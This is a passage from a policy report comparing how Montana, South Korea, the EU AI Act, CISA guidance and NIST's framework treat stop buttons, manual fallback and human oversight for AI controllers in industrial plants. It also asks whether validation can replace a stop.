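The enacted law also covers fewer systems. It applies only to "critical" AI, which makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one. The law doesn't define such a decision, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). Other state laws use the phrase for decisions about loans, jobs and similar matters. A company could argue that opening a valve isn't the kind of decision the legislature had in mind, even though it can have consequences.

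Another change may make it harder to restore the requirement. The act lets the state restrict computing only when necessary for a "compelling government interest". The introduced bill listed shutting down AI in critical infrastructure as an example of such an interest. The Montana Legislature replaced that example in the enacted version with ensuring that a facility develops a risk management policy. Interests not listed in the act can still qualify, so a state agency or city could defend a shutdown rule, but it would have less support in the text.

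Neither the enacted law nor MultiState's account gives a reason for the change. Zolnikov told Pluribus News that most states were regulating AI out of "fear-mongering" and making things unfair to business. That view may explain the law's general direction, but he had put the shutdown requirement in the bill himself.

As of spring 2025, no other state had copied the infrastructure section, according to MultiState. Arizona passed a narrower law that stops local governments from restricting people's use of computing power at home. New Hampshire was considering adding a right to compute to its constitution, but the proposal had gained less support.

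South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, classifies AI used in energy supply, drinking water and nuclear facilities as "high-impact". Companies that provide such systems must manage the systems' risks and arrange human supervision, but the act itself doesn't specify a stop button.

### Voluntary guidance for operational technology

The most detailed advice for plants comes from the principles that CISA and its partner agencies published in December 2025. The agencies ask operators to be able to return every process that uses AI to "traditional automation or manual" control. Operators at Yokkaichi would have to return to manual control, because conventional automation had never been able to run those valves.

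The agencies would also limit how far AI controls equipment without a person involved in its decisions. They warn that problems with AI that acts directly on a process can escalate before operators notice. They would treat a system like the learned controller at Yokkaichi, which moves two valves by itself, with caution. Its six-month trial, in which operators entered the recommendations by hand, is closer to what they prefer. That arrangement doesn't suit a process as fast as the one in the narrow vessel.

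The agencies' advice is stricter for large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in a plant. They also prefer designs that send data out of the plant's network without giving outsiders lasting access to the network. A hosted model that controls valves would have to send commands back in, which would be hard to reconcile with this advice.

Operators can use contracts to gain more control over suppliers. The agencies suggest that a contract specify when the operator can turn AI features off, and that operators ask whether a product works on site without a constant internet connection. They also want suppliers to disclose signs that their AI could act inappropriately. A plant with these terms would be better prepared if its supplier went bankrupt or a government withdrew the model.

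The principles also tell operators to check whether an established technology would do the job before they choose AI. They warn that false alarms from AI can cause unnecessary downtime, and say that AI should fail without disrupting critical operations. To meet this last aim, a plant needs a fallback that keeps the process running, because a stop alone would interrupt it.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is more general. Under its Manage 2.4 outcome, an organization has ways to replace, disengage or deactivate an AI system whose performance or results don't fit its intended use, and people know who is responsible for doing so. If the tank's level kept leaving its permitted band, somebody would need the authority to take the controller out of service. The plant would still need its ordinary emergency stop for hazards outside the controller.

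### Can validation replace a stop?

These texts differ widely in legal force:

| Text | Status | Stop or fallback | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Binding on high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Override and a stop in a safe state, where appropriate and proportionate, with backup plans optional | No duty to keep one |
| Commission's draft guidelines | Advice, not yet final | None, since they cover only classification | None |
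| prEN 18229-3 | Draft of a voluntary standard | Clauses on override, reversal and safe states | No heading for it |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Binding | Risk management policy only | No duty to keep one |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Binding | Human supervision | Not specified |
| CISA's joint principles | Advice | Return to conventional or manual control | Known good state and backup |
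| NIST's AI framework | Advice, which Montana's law names as one option to consider | Ways to disengage or deactivate the AI | Not specified |

The proposed AI kill-switch laws in Washington and California would add binding shutdown powers, but neither has passed.

None of these texts says that a controller no longer needs a stop once it has passed its tests. The AI Act comes closest to rejecting that idea outright. Under Article 14, human oversight is meant particularly for risks that "persist despite the application of other requirements", and those requirements include accuracy and robustness under Article 15. A provider therefore can't satisfy Article 14 just by showing that it has met Article 15.

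Validation also can't take a controller out of the high-risk category under the test based on failure, because that test depends on whether a failure would endanger people, however rarely it happens. A controller that would overfill the heating company's tank once in 1,000 years is classified the same way as one that would do so once in ten years.

Good test results might still affect which oversight measures are proportionate. A provider could argue that a very reliable controller needs only a simple stop, or that a stop would do more harm than good. It is not yet clear how far authorities will accept these arguments, because the duty hasn't started to apply.

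The voluntary guidance treats testing and intervention as separate needs. The CISA principles recommend thorough testing before deployment and continued validation afterwards, but they state that "incidents are inevitable" and also recommend a way to bypass the AI. NIST's framework lists testing, monitoring and the ability to shut a system down as complementary approaches to safety.

Montana's law gives operators the most freedom to rely on validation. It doesn't require a stop, though it doesn't mention testing as an alternative to one. An operator could write a policy that depends mostly on the controller's test results, but would have to defend it as reasonable. The bill as introduced would have required a working way to disable the AI, however good those results were.
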